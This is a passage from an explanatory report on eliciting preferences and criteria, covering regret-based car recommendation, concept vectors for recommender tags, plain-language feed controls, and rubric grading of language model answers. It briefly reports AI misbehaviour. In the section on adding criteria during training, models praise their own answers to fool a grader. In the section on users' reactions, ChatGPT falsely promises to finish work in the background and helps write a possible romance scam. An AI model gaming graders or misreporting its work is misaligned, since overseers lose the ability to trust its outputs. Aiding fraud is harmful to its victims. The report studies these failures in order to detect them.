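In *Online Feature Elicitation in Interactive Optimization* (2009), Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani studied this problem for a buyer whose other preferences the seller already knows. They extended the method to buyers whose other preferences are also unknown in *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility* (2010). Their example is a buyer who wants a safe car, which may mean airbags and child restraints to a parent, but brakes and roll bars to someone who likes fast cars.

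The catalogue lists all these features, so the seller can treat "safe" as an unknown rule about them. Let c(x) be 1 if car x satisfies the buyer's rule and 0 if it doesn't. The buyer's utility is

u(x; c) = r(x) + p × c(x),

where r(x) is the value of the car's listed features and p is a bonus for safety. The system asks questions such as "Do you consider this car safe?" and discards every rule that contradicts an answer.

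The *maximum regret* of recommending car x is the most that the buyer could lose by taking it instead of the best car:

MR(x) = max [u(x′; c) − u(x; c)], over all remaining rules c and all cars x′.

The system recommends the car with the lowest maximum regret. It stops asking questions once that value, the *minimax regret*, is small enough.

Suppose p is 4 and there are three possible rules. The buyer may require airbags, automatic braking, or both.

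| Car | Airbags | Automatic braking | r | Utility if safe means airbags | Utility if safe means braking | Utility if safe means both | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadster | No | No | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Hatchback | Yes | No | 9 | 13 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Estate | Yes | Yes | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| Van | No | Yes | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 9 |

A system that tolerates a loss of 1 can recommend the hatchback without asking anything. Otherwise, it asks whether the hatchback is safe. If the buyer says yes, the rule must be airbags alone, and the hatchback is the best car. If the buyer says no, the roadster is best under both remaining rules. The van might still be safe by the buyer's definition, but it would be worth only 8 even with the bonus. In general, the system can stop asking about the rule once every car that might be safe has an r at least p below the best car's.

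This shortcut applies only to the current catalogue. If the dealer adds a second van with automatic braking, no airbags and an r of 8, a buyer who equates safety with braking would value it at 12, so the system would have to ask again. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) makes the same point about transplant policies. It estimates the weights themselves, instead of stopping when regret is small, so that people's preferences can be reused as the available policies change.

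In simulations with 30 yes-or-no features, Boutilier and colleagues compared two ways of choosing questions. In the first, the system asks about the car it would currently recommend, or about the rival that would cause the most regret. The second is a standard method for learning a whole rule. When the bonus was 5 per cent of the highest possible r, the first method needed about five questions to reach the target for reducing regret, and the second needed nearly 30. When the bonus was 50 per cent, the first needed about 25 and the second more than 60.

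If the buyer's other preferences are also unknown, their choices become harder to interpret. A buyer who chooses the hatchback over the roadster may like it more, or may like it less but consider it safe. Let r be a car's value to the buyer apart from safety, and p the bonus for being safe. If the hatchback is safe and the roadster isn't, the choice implies only that r(hatchback) + p is greater than r(roadster). If neither is safe, r(hatchback) must be greater than r(roadster). The system records which condition applies under each possible rule for what counts as safe. It also splits the maximum regret into a part due to the unknown weights and a part due to the unknown rule, and asks about whichever is larger.

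With 20 features, this method halved the minimax regret in about 12 questions. The buyer's actual loss was much smaller, at about 3 per cent of the initial minimax regret after ten questions. The system found the best product after about 35 questions on average. But these buyers were simulated, and the method treats every answer as correct.

The catalogue must also contain the features that define the concept. If a buyer thinks bright colours make a car safe and the catalogue doesn't list colour, they may give different answers about two cars with identical entries, and no rule based on the catalogue will fit both answers. For aesthetic and visual features, Boutilier and colleagues recommend collaborative filtering, which learns features from many people's ratings.

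### Finding a direction for "violent"

Collaborative filtering gives every film an embedding, but none of its numbers is labelled "violent" or "funny". Göpfert, Haig and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems*, look for such properties after training. They call these properties *soft attributes* because there is no agreed record of which films have them. To find them, they use *concept activation vectors*, which other researchers had developed to test whether an image classifier had learned concepts such as stripes.

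To find the vector for "violent", the researchers train the embeddings on ratings alone and then look at people who have used the tag. Each film i that a person tagged as violent should score higher than each film j that the same person tagged only with other words. The vector v minimises

Σ ln(1 + exp(−v · (φ(i) − φ(j)))),

plus a penalty on large values. FERL uses the same loss for feature traces, with positions of the robot's hand instead of films. Every comparison stays within one person's tags, so people can disagree about how violent a film must be to deserve the tag.

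The earlier example had a musical at (2, 4), a comedy at (−2, 2), a horror film at (−3, −1) and a western at (3, −3). If people tag the horror film and the western as violent, the vector (0, −1) separates them from the others. It gives the western a score of 3, the horror film 1, the comedy −2 and the musical −4. For a viewer at (1, 0), the western ranks first with a score of 3. If this viewer asks for something less violent, the service subtracts the violence vector from the viewer's vector. The result is (1, 1), and the musical now ranks first with a score of 6.

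Suppose people tag the musical and the horror film as having memorable music. No vector scores both films above the other two, for the same reason that no viewer could have them as their top two.

Göpfert and colleagues tested 164 popular MovieLens tags, using 50-dimensional embeddings from matrix factorisation. Given one film that a person had tagged with the word and one they had not, the vectors identified the tagged film about 80 per cent of the time on held-out data. Accuracy was 82 per cent when the researchers instead trained a neural network and took the vectors from its inner layers. One possible reason for the difference is that a straight direction in an embedding can represent a taste for as much violence as possible or as little as possible, but not for a moderate amount. The change of model may also have contributed.

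Some words also have several senses. "Funny" can mean slapstick to one person and political satire to another. To separate the senses, the researchers divide users into groups and fit a vector to each group. They then move each user to the group whose vector best explains that user's tags, and repeat until the groups stop changing. To test the method on tags whose true senses they knew, they merged related tags into one, such as "zombies", "ghosts" and "vampires" into "monsters". They also added an artificial tag that depended on whether a film came out in an odd or even year.

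| Tag | Accuracy with one sense | Accuracy with several senses |
|---|---|---|
| Monsters (merged) | 71.8% | 89.2% |
| Funny (merged) | 70.5% | 87.4% |
| Intrigue (merged) | 66.0% | 83.4% |
| Relationship (merged) | 63.4% | 84.0% |
| Horror (a genre) | 79.0% | 83.3% |
| Odd year | 50.5% | 59.3% |

Allowing a tag to have several senses raised accuracy by nine points even for the odd-year tag, which has only one sense. Part of every gain therefore probably comes from the extra flexibility, but accuracy rose about twice as much for the merged tags.

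The researchers measured how well the vectors agreed with a separate data set, in which 100 people had compared films on 60 attributes, using a scale from −1 to 1. Vectors learned from MovieLens tags scored 0.20 with one sense and 0.39 with several. The 0.39 is somewhat inflated, because the researchers matched each person to a sense using the same judgements they were predicting. Vectors trained on such comparisons scored 0.52 with one sense and 0.67 with several, so asking people to compare films on an attribute is more informative than collecting their tags.

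The odd-year tag shows the limit of the method. Whether a film was released in an odd year is an objective fact, but it has no direction in the embedding because it doesn't help predict ratings. Göpfert and colleagues conclude that an attribute without a vector is of limited use for expressing preferences. That may be true of the population as a whole, but an individual can still care about such an attribute, as a viewer might who refuses to watch films in which a dog dies. If too few other people's ratings depend on this, the embedding won't capture it, and tagging more films won't help the service predict which other films the viewer would avoid.

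The researchers also simulated viewers who asked for "more" or "less" of an attribute up to 25 times, and the recommendations improved. In the MovieLens version, however, the viewers' words meant exactly what the service's vectors represented, so misunderstandings were impossible. The study included no live users.

### Requests and profiles in plain language

A written description of a film may mention the dog even if the ratings don't reflect it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, therefore match people's requests to text about each item. They add the result to the usual score:

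score = engagement score + w × match between the request and the item.

A large platform may have billions of items, too many for a language model to judge against every request. The researchers had a language model make 220,000 such judgements in advance. They then trained one network to turn requests into vectors and another to turn film summaries into vectors, so that the product of the two vectors approximates the model's judgement. A new request needs only one new vector. The limits on embedding dimension still apply, but each film's vector now comes from its summary and can represent properties that nobody's ratings depend on.

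Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, spent eight minutes with each of two versions of a recommender based on their past ratings. Both versions had filters for genre and decade, and one also accepted written requests.

| Measure | Filters and written requests | Filters only |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of control, out of 7 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Ease of expressing preferences, out of 7 | 6.2 | 3.2 |
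| Satisfaction with recommendations, out of 7 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Recommended films already seen | 5% | 15% |
| Recommended films marked "interested" | 16% | 14% |

All the differences except the last were significant. But the researchers set w to 0.995, so the ranking depended almost entirely on the request. The study therefore doesn't show how well a service could balance requests against past behaviour. The participants were also film enthusiasts choosing among mostly well-known films, which the language models had probably encountered in training. The method cannot handle requests about a whole feed, such as one for half comedies and half documentaries.

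Other systems draft a written profile of a person's tastes, which the person can edit. A viewer who finds "enjoys crime dramas" in their profile could add "but not graphic violence". *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) instead proposes a log of the user's own instructions, with "up" and "down" controls beside each one. In this report's terms, the words add a feature and the controls adjust its weight. If "more posts about gardening" changes the feed too much, the user can turn the instruction down without rewriting it.

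*Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) lets people replace click-based ranking altogether. A user of the social network Bluesky describes the feed they want, and a language model proposes sources and criteria, which the user can edit. The model then scores posts against those criteria, and the user decides how much relevance, recency and popularity count. Fifteen people tried the system over several weeks and, in interviews, described finding new content, filtering out irrelevant or toxic posts and feeling more in control. They also found that building a feed took more effort than they were used to, and their comments suggested that combining written criteria with engagement signals might work better.

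### Getting people to keep their instructions up to date

Many people who set up such controls soon forget about them. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested whether prompts within the feed help. Its browser extension for YouTube Shorts lets people name something they want to see more of or avoid. It then asks them about borderline videos, such as whether a clip on human culture counts as a "scientific fun fact". It can also suggest a new preference. For example, if someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, it offers to create an instruction to avoid such clips. This is similar to a robot asking for a new feature after a push that its existing features can't explain, except that the user only has to accept a suggested name.

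The extension acts on these preferences by adding and removing videos, and by simulating clicks and viewing to steer YouTube's own recommendations. For ten days, eight people used the full system, while seven used a version in which they had to open the settings and start each update themselves.

| Measure | With prompts and automatic updates | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to preferences per person | 11.5 | 0.14 |
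| Videos that participants wanted to see | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Viewing time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |

Participants rated the two versions about equally easy to use. The better feeds came largely from updates that ran automatically, whereas people in the other group started updates themselves, fewer than twice each on average. So the difference in feed quality doesn't measure how much the prompts helped the system learn people's concepts. The sample was also small and came from a university.

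A separate test measured that understanding more directly. Participants judged whether 408 videos matched preferences they had written. The researchers then scored each video by comparing a language model's description of it with the short title of the preference. A matching video scored higher than a non-matching one about 90 per cent of the time. This fell to 84 per cent when the title was expanded into a list of topics, as the extension does. Participants judged the videos against the title alone, which may have favoured the title-only comparison.

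Most participants wrote preferences about topics, and few wrote about the variety or pace of their feed or about compulsive viewing. Barua and colleagues suggest that prompts tied to the current video draw attention to its content. Some participants wanted to specify a video's style or intent, which the system's embeddings may not capture.

### What the large platforms offer

Several platforms now accept written requests. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (February 2026) introduced a tool for its social network Threads in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. A user writes a public post that starts with "Dear Algo" and says what they want to see more or less of. The request changes their feed for three days, and other people can repost it to apply it to their own. Three days is long enough to avoid spoilers for a television programme,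 but a lasting preference would need repeated requests. People may also be reluctant to post a request publicly if it concerns their health or a bereavement.

Instagram, also owned by Meta, took a different approach in December 2025 with "Your Algorithm", as Android Central's *'Dear Algo,' Threads made it easy for me to control my feed's algorithm* reports. It shows users the interests the system has inferred and lets them edit the list. At first, it covered only Reels, the app's short videos. Android Authority describes a feature on X that uses the company's Grok AI to show people more of what they like.

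YouTube's help page describes an experimental custom feed for English-speaking users in the United States. Users create the feed with a prompt, such as a request for guided meditations under ten minutes to unwind after work. They can have one custom feed at a time, and the prompt expires after 30 days without use. When YouTube first tested the feature, it told users that a prompt would update their existing home recommendations, according to Social Media Today. The help page now describes a separate feed beside the main one. Videos watched in the custom feed enter the user's viewing history and may influence the main feed. Because that influence comes from what the user watched, the main feed may reflect that they watched meditations but not that they wanted short ones for after work.

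Neither Meta nor YouTube gives test results on these pages, and independent evidence is scarce. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires audits of large platforms, including their controls over recommendations. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined the audit reports and found that they overlook how people experience those controls. The reports for Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical in method and conclusions, although the two platforms have different users.

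An outside group could adapt Mozilla's test of YouTube's buttons to written requests. Volunteers would write requests, a browser extension would submit a random half of them, and researchers would compare the resulting feeds. The researchers would also have to ask each volunteer whether the new videos were what they meant. If a service filled the feed with slapstick after a request for "funny" videos, the comparison would show a large effect even if the volunteer had wanted satire.

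## How are missing criteria found in judgements of language model answers?

Developers often score a language model's answers with a *rubric*, a list of criteria in words, each with a weight. A second language model, the grader, gives each criterion a mark g of 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, compute an answer's score as

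(w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …) / (sum of the positive weights).

The rubric score is again θ · Φ, with the criteria as features, so a quality that no criterion mentions adds nothing to the score. In the researchers' example, someone asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric's only criterion, worth 9 points, is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. Two answers mention this, but one adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds an unnecessary remark about solubility in acid. Both score 9/9 = 1. Training favours answers that score above the average for their question, so it treats these two alike, as the coffee robot does with paths A and C.

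Rezaei and colleagues also derive a limit on the harm. Suppose a person's true reward is a weighted sum of criteria, and the rubric contains some of them with the right weights. Each training step then differs from the ideal step by at most

S × (sum of the absolute weights of the omitted criteria),

where S is the typical size of the gradient of an answer's log-probability. Halving the omitted weight halves this limit. But the result doesn't cover a rubric with a criterion that nobody holds, which would introduce an error of its own.

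### Graders change their criteria as they grade

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found that people struggle to give a complete list of criteria in advance. They built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's output, and watched nine industry practitioners use it. The model's task was to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe them. Participants had up to 40 minutes to choose criteria, grade outputs as good or bad, and settle on a set of checks.

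Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most entries were proper nouns. People need criteria to grade outputs but work out those criteria by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*.

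Participants sometimes interpreted the same criterion differently. All of them wanted no hashtags in the output, but one meant that the model should ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol and so suited only the second participant.

Some of this drift reveals preferences that people already had but hadn't thought to mention. Relaxing "all" to "most" may be different, since participants could have lowered their standards to match what the model produced. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants kept adapting them to the outputs they were grading, and new outputs can always prompt further changes. Their study can't establish this, because it observed only nine experts working briefly on one task.

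Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues later found similar changes in nutrition and mathematics teaching. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), they asked experts, ordinary users and five language models to write criteria twice, first from the prompt alone and then after reading an answer. All three groups changed their criteria, and the second versions resembled one another more because every group now wrote about features visible in the answer. Experts added criteria in response to errors and ordinary users in response to gaps, but the language models did neither.

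In *EvalAssist* (2024), Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues studied 15 practitioners who ran 131 evaluations with a language model as judge. When the judge disagreed with them, the practitioners sometimes rewrote the criterion and sometimes changed their own verdict, so an early grade may reflect a standard the person has since abandoned. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), over three rounds, evaluators reduced many criteria to a few general impressions and relied on cues such as length and the number of references.

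### Principles that reconstruct the choices

Researchers can avoid asking for a list by collecting choices between answers and working backwards to the criteria. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, look for a short list of principles, or *constitution*, from which a language model can reproduce people's choices. Their method has five steps:

1. A language model reads each pair of answers and the person's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
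2. The method groups similar principles together.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. A language model applies each principle to all the pairs, and the method counts how many choices the principle gets right and wrong.
5. The method drops principles that apply to fewer than a tenth of the pairs or don't help, and keeps those with the largest surplus of right over wrong.

Language models predict most people's choices fairly well without a constitution, so success on ordinary data wouldn't show that the principles explain anything. The researchers therefore also tested the method on a set of human judgements with every choice reversed. GPT-4o agreed with 27 per cent of the reversed choices without principles, and with 66 per cent of new ones when given principles learned from 65 pairs. That is a large gain, but reversing GPT-4o's unaided verdicts would have scored about 73 per cent,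 so the constitution lost some of the information in those verdicts. When the researchers skipped the testing and filtering steps, the principles did no better than chance on reversed data.

The method also found criteria that few people would write into a rubric. The table shows how often each principle picked the same answer as the person, and the brackets show the share of pairs it applied to. Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, is a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers.

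| Prefer the answer that … | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| is overly long | 57.1% (97.1%) | 57.7% (96.9%) |
| uses a numbered list | 62.3% (45.5%) | 71.6% (17.7%) |
| puts neutrality before information | 40.8% (10.2%) | 58.0% (46.2%) |
| is overly general and vague | 26.8% (9.6%) | 26.1% (23.1%) |

Findeis and colleagues warn that several different constitutions may fit the same choices equally well, and that a few principles can't capture everything behind a judgement.

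### Features of the difference between two answers

In Inverse Constitutional AI, a language model proposes the criteria. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, find the features first and name them afterwards. They turn the two answers in each pair into embeddings and subtract one from the other. A small network called a *sparse autoencoder* then converts the difference into 32 numbers, which are the features. Only about four of them are non-zero for a typical pair.

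Next, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes how the answers in each pair differ. A second model uses only that description to label 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard the description if the labels don't match the feature. Finally, they fit a choice model that estimates how much each feature raises or lowers an answer's chance of winning, holding answer length constant.

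The first two steps don't use people's choices, so a developer can check which preferences a data set could reveal before paying anyone to judge the answers. If both answers in every pair are equally formal, the choices contain no information about formality. People received the same instructions for starting conversations in PRISM and in another data set, Community Alignment. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's answers came from one model prompted to express diverse values, and they differed more in content.

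The researchers measured how much the features explain by comparing them with a reward model trained on the full text. They used AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The last column gives the features' improvement over guessing as a share of the reward model's improvement.

| Data set | Reward model | Features | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.671 | 77% |
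| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF, on helpfulness and harmlessness | 0.789 | 0.587 | 30% |

The average is 67 per cent. On LMArena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and people often chose an unsafe answer over a correct refusal. The researchers reversed the 1,000 choices in which this feature was strongest and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent (guessing scores 25 per cent), and its other abilities did not change significantly.

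Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI, using the top ten features or principles from each method on each of five data sets. Of their 50 features, 43 significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles from Inverse Constitutional AI. Inverse Constitutional AI also missed LMArena users' preference for unsafe answers. Its principles tended to be broader, and some still helped predict choices when the researchers combined both lists.

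### What unexplained preferences can show

The gap between the features and the reward model is evidence of missing criteria, because the reward model predicts choices that the features don't. On HH-RLHF, the gap is 0.202. The full embeddings of the answers score 0.647, which is still 0.142 below the reward model, so most of the gap existed before the autoencoder reduced the embeddings to 32 features. Adding more features didn't improve predictions. Adding the question and its interaction with the answer raised the embeddings' score to 0.674, so some of the missing criteria probably concern how well an answer suits its question.

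The gap between the reward model and perfect prediction is harder to interpret because it may come from careless choices, disagreement between annotators, or criteria that the reward model also lacks. A larger reward model was barely more accurate on Community Alignment (68.7 per cent instead of 68.6), but both models received the same text. If an annotator looked up a claim and found it false, neither model would have a record of the search.

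A second language model can't establish whether a reward model disagrees with a person because it lacks a criterion or because the person's choice was noisy. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 label the HH-RLHF answers for 19 features that the researchers had chosen themselves, including helpfulness and harmlessness. In 26 per cent of pairs, an existing reward model gave the higher score to the answer that the person had rejected. GPT-4 agreed with the person on 86 per cent of the pairs where the reward model did so both before and after training on this data, but on only 34 per cent of the pairs where the reward model disagreed with the person both times. Revel and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to noisy human choices, but two language models that lacked the same criterion would also agree with each other against the person.

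### Adding criteria during training

A rubric that is adequate at the start of training can become inadequate as the model changes. Rezaei and colleagues cite models that learned to praise their own answers, for example by announcing that the advice they were about to give was the most relevant. This often fooled the grader, and few people would think to prohibit it in advance.

The OnlineRubrics method extends the rubric at every training step. The model being trained and a comparison model, which can be an earlier version of it, answer the same question. Another language model, o3-mini, lists differences between the two answers that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria with weights. Eight such comparisons add about eight criteria for that question, after duplicates are removed. The grader then scores the answers on both the old and new criteria. One new criterion was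 that the response "avoids over-specification and over-enumeration".

The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model on human-written rubrics, with and without additions. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's. For GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, the researchers trained separate models on experts' rubrics.

| Rubric | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA |
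|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| With fixed general criteria added | 44.4% | 30.3% | 53.8% | 36.6% |
| With criteria from single answers added | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% | 33.6% |
| With criteria from pairs of answers added | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% | 38.1% |

Comparing two answers produced better criteria than reading one. The largest gain is 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, but it shrinks to 2.4 after adjustment for length, and the fixed general criteria do almost as well on the adjusted score. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from longer answers.

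The method's comparisons also contain no human choices. o3-mini selects the differences that matter, judges which answer is better and weights each new criterion. The best evidence that people would approve of these choices is the trained model's score on new questions, graded with rubrics written by people. That score rose from 61.0 to 63.2 on general questions and from 39.2 to 41.5 on expert ones.

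Newer work tries to make generated rubrics more reliable. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests proposed criteria on synthetic pairs of answers before adding them to a rubric. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues) provides a large collection of questions with rubrics for training models that write rubrics or use them to score answers.

### Reading users' reactions

Chatbot users also react to failures without being asked to judge an answer. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), from OpenAI, describes a way to use these reactions. Reasoning models search past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it, for signs that the user's mood got worse. They then work out whether ChatGPT caused this and group similar failures, without being given a list of failures to look for.

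In one conversation, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to finish work in the background, which it couldn't do, and the user waited for hours. In another, it ended almost every message, including eight in a row, by asking whether the user wanted it to continue. A grader that scored each message separately could have passed all eight, because the problem was the repetition. Sheahan considered this only a borderline breach of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. Users' reactions may therefore reveal problems that those rules barely cover.

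Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of the Model Spec. If 3 per cent of other conversations contained a breach, for example, about 6 per cent of these would, and the reasoning model would still have to rule out the other 94 per cent. On a test set labelled by experts, more capable models detected problems more accurately, with GPT-5 ahead of o3 and o3 ahead of o1.

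The method can find failures that users don't recognise, as long as their mood still suffers. It would miss flattery or a confident falsehood that delights the user. Sheahan found one example partly by luck. ChatGPT had helped to write what may have been a romance scam, and the search found it only because the user's messages to the intended recipient expressed distress.

### Predicting a choice without knowing the reason

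In the Community Alignment dataset, mentioning sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Indifference to the environment seems an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. When Movva and colleagues read the conversations, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. One person had asked what to wear to a formal event, and another how to build a website.

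Suppose that only one answer in each of 100 pairs mentions sustainability. The subject is off-topic in 90 pairs, where that answer wins 20 per cent of the time, and relevant in the other 10, where it wins 70 per cent of the time. The answer mentioning sustainability then wins 18 + 7 = 25 of the 100 pairs, so the criterion "avoid sustainability" predicts 75 per cent of the choices. But a model trained on that criterion would also avoid the subject when a company asked how to cut its emissions. The right criterion is relevance, which depends on the question as well as the answer.

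Annotators' own explanations provide a partial check. For 5,000 choices on Community Alignment, a language model judged whether the annotator's stated reason matched any of the four or so features active in that pair. It found a match for 60.4 per cent of the choices, compared with 33.3 per cent when the features were drawn at random from the inactive ones. The features are clearly related to people's reasons, but a third of the explanations would match by chance, and people don't always know why they chose an answer.

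All these methods also depend on a language model to put the criteria into words. If a nurse prefers answers that follow the order of her ward's handover sheet, a model that has never seen the sheet may call them "well organised". This description would predict many of her choices, but the model would then reward any tidy answer. Factual accuracy is a more serious gap. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers because embeddings probably don't record correctness, and the language models in Szymanski and colleagues' study didn't write criteria in response to errors. In the limewater example, Rezaei and colleagues treat the claim that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide as a desirable addition, but sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion rewarding that claim would reward a false statement.

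A well-worded criterion can still fail when a grader applies it. *Learning to judge* (2026) reports that language models write sensible criteria but score less reliably with them on factual tasks. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers used a small language model to reverse the meaning of criteria for 1,000 health conversations and left the answers unchanged. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8 per cent of cases for answers written by Gemma and 32.2 per cent for those written by LLaMA. Some reversals may have been faulty despite the researchers' manual checks, but the grader often seems to have scored something other than what the criterion described.

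A developer can test a suspected criterion by editing an answer to change only that quality, then asking the same people to choose again. If removing an off-topic paragraph about sustainability makes an answer more popular, but removing an equally off-topic paragraph about fashion history does so just as often, people object to the digression, not its subject.
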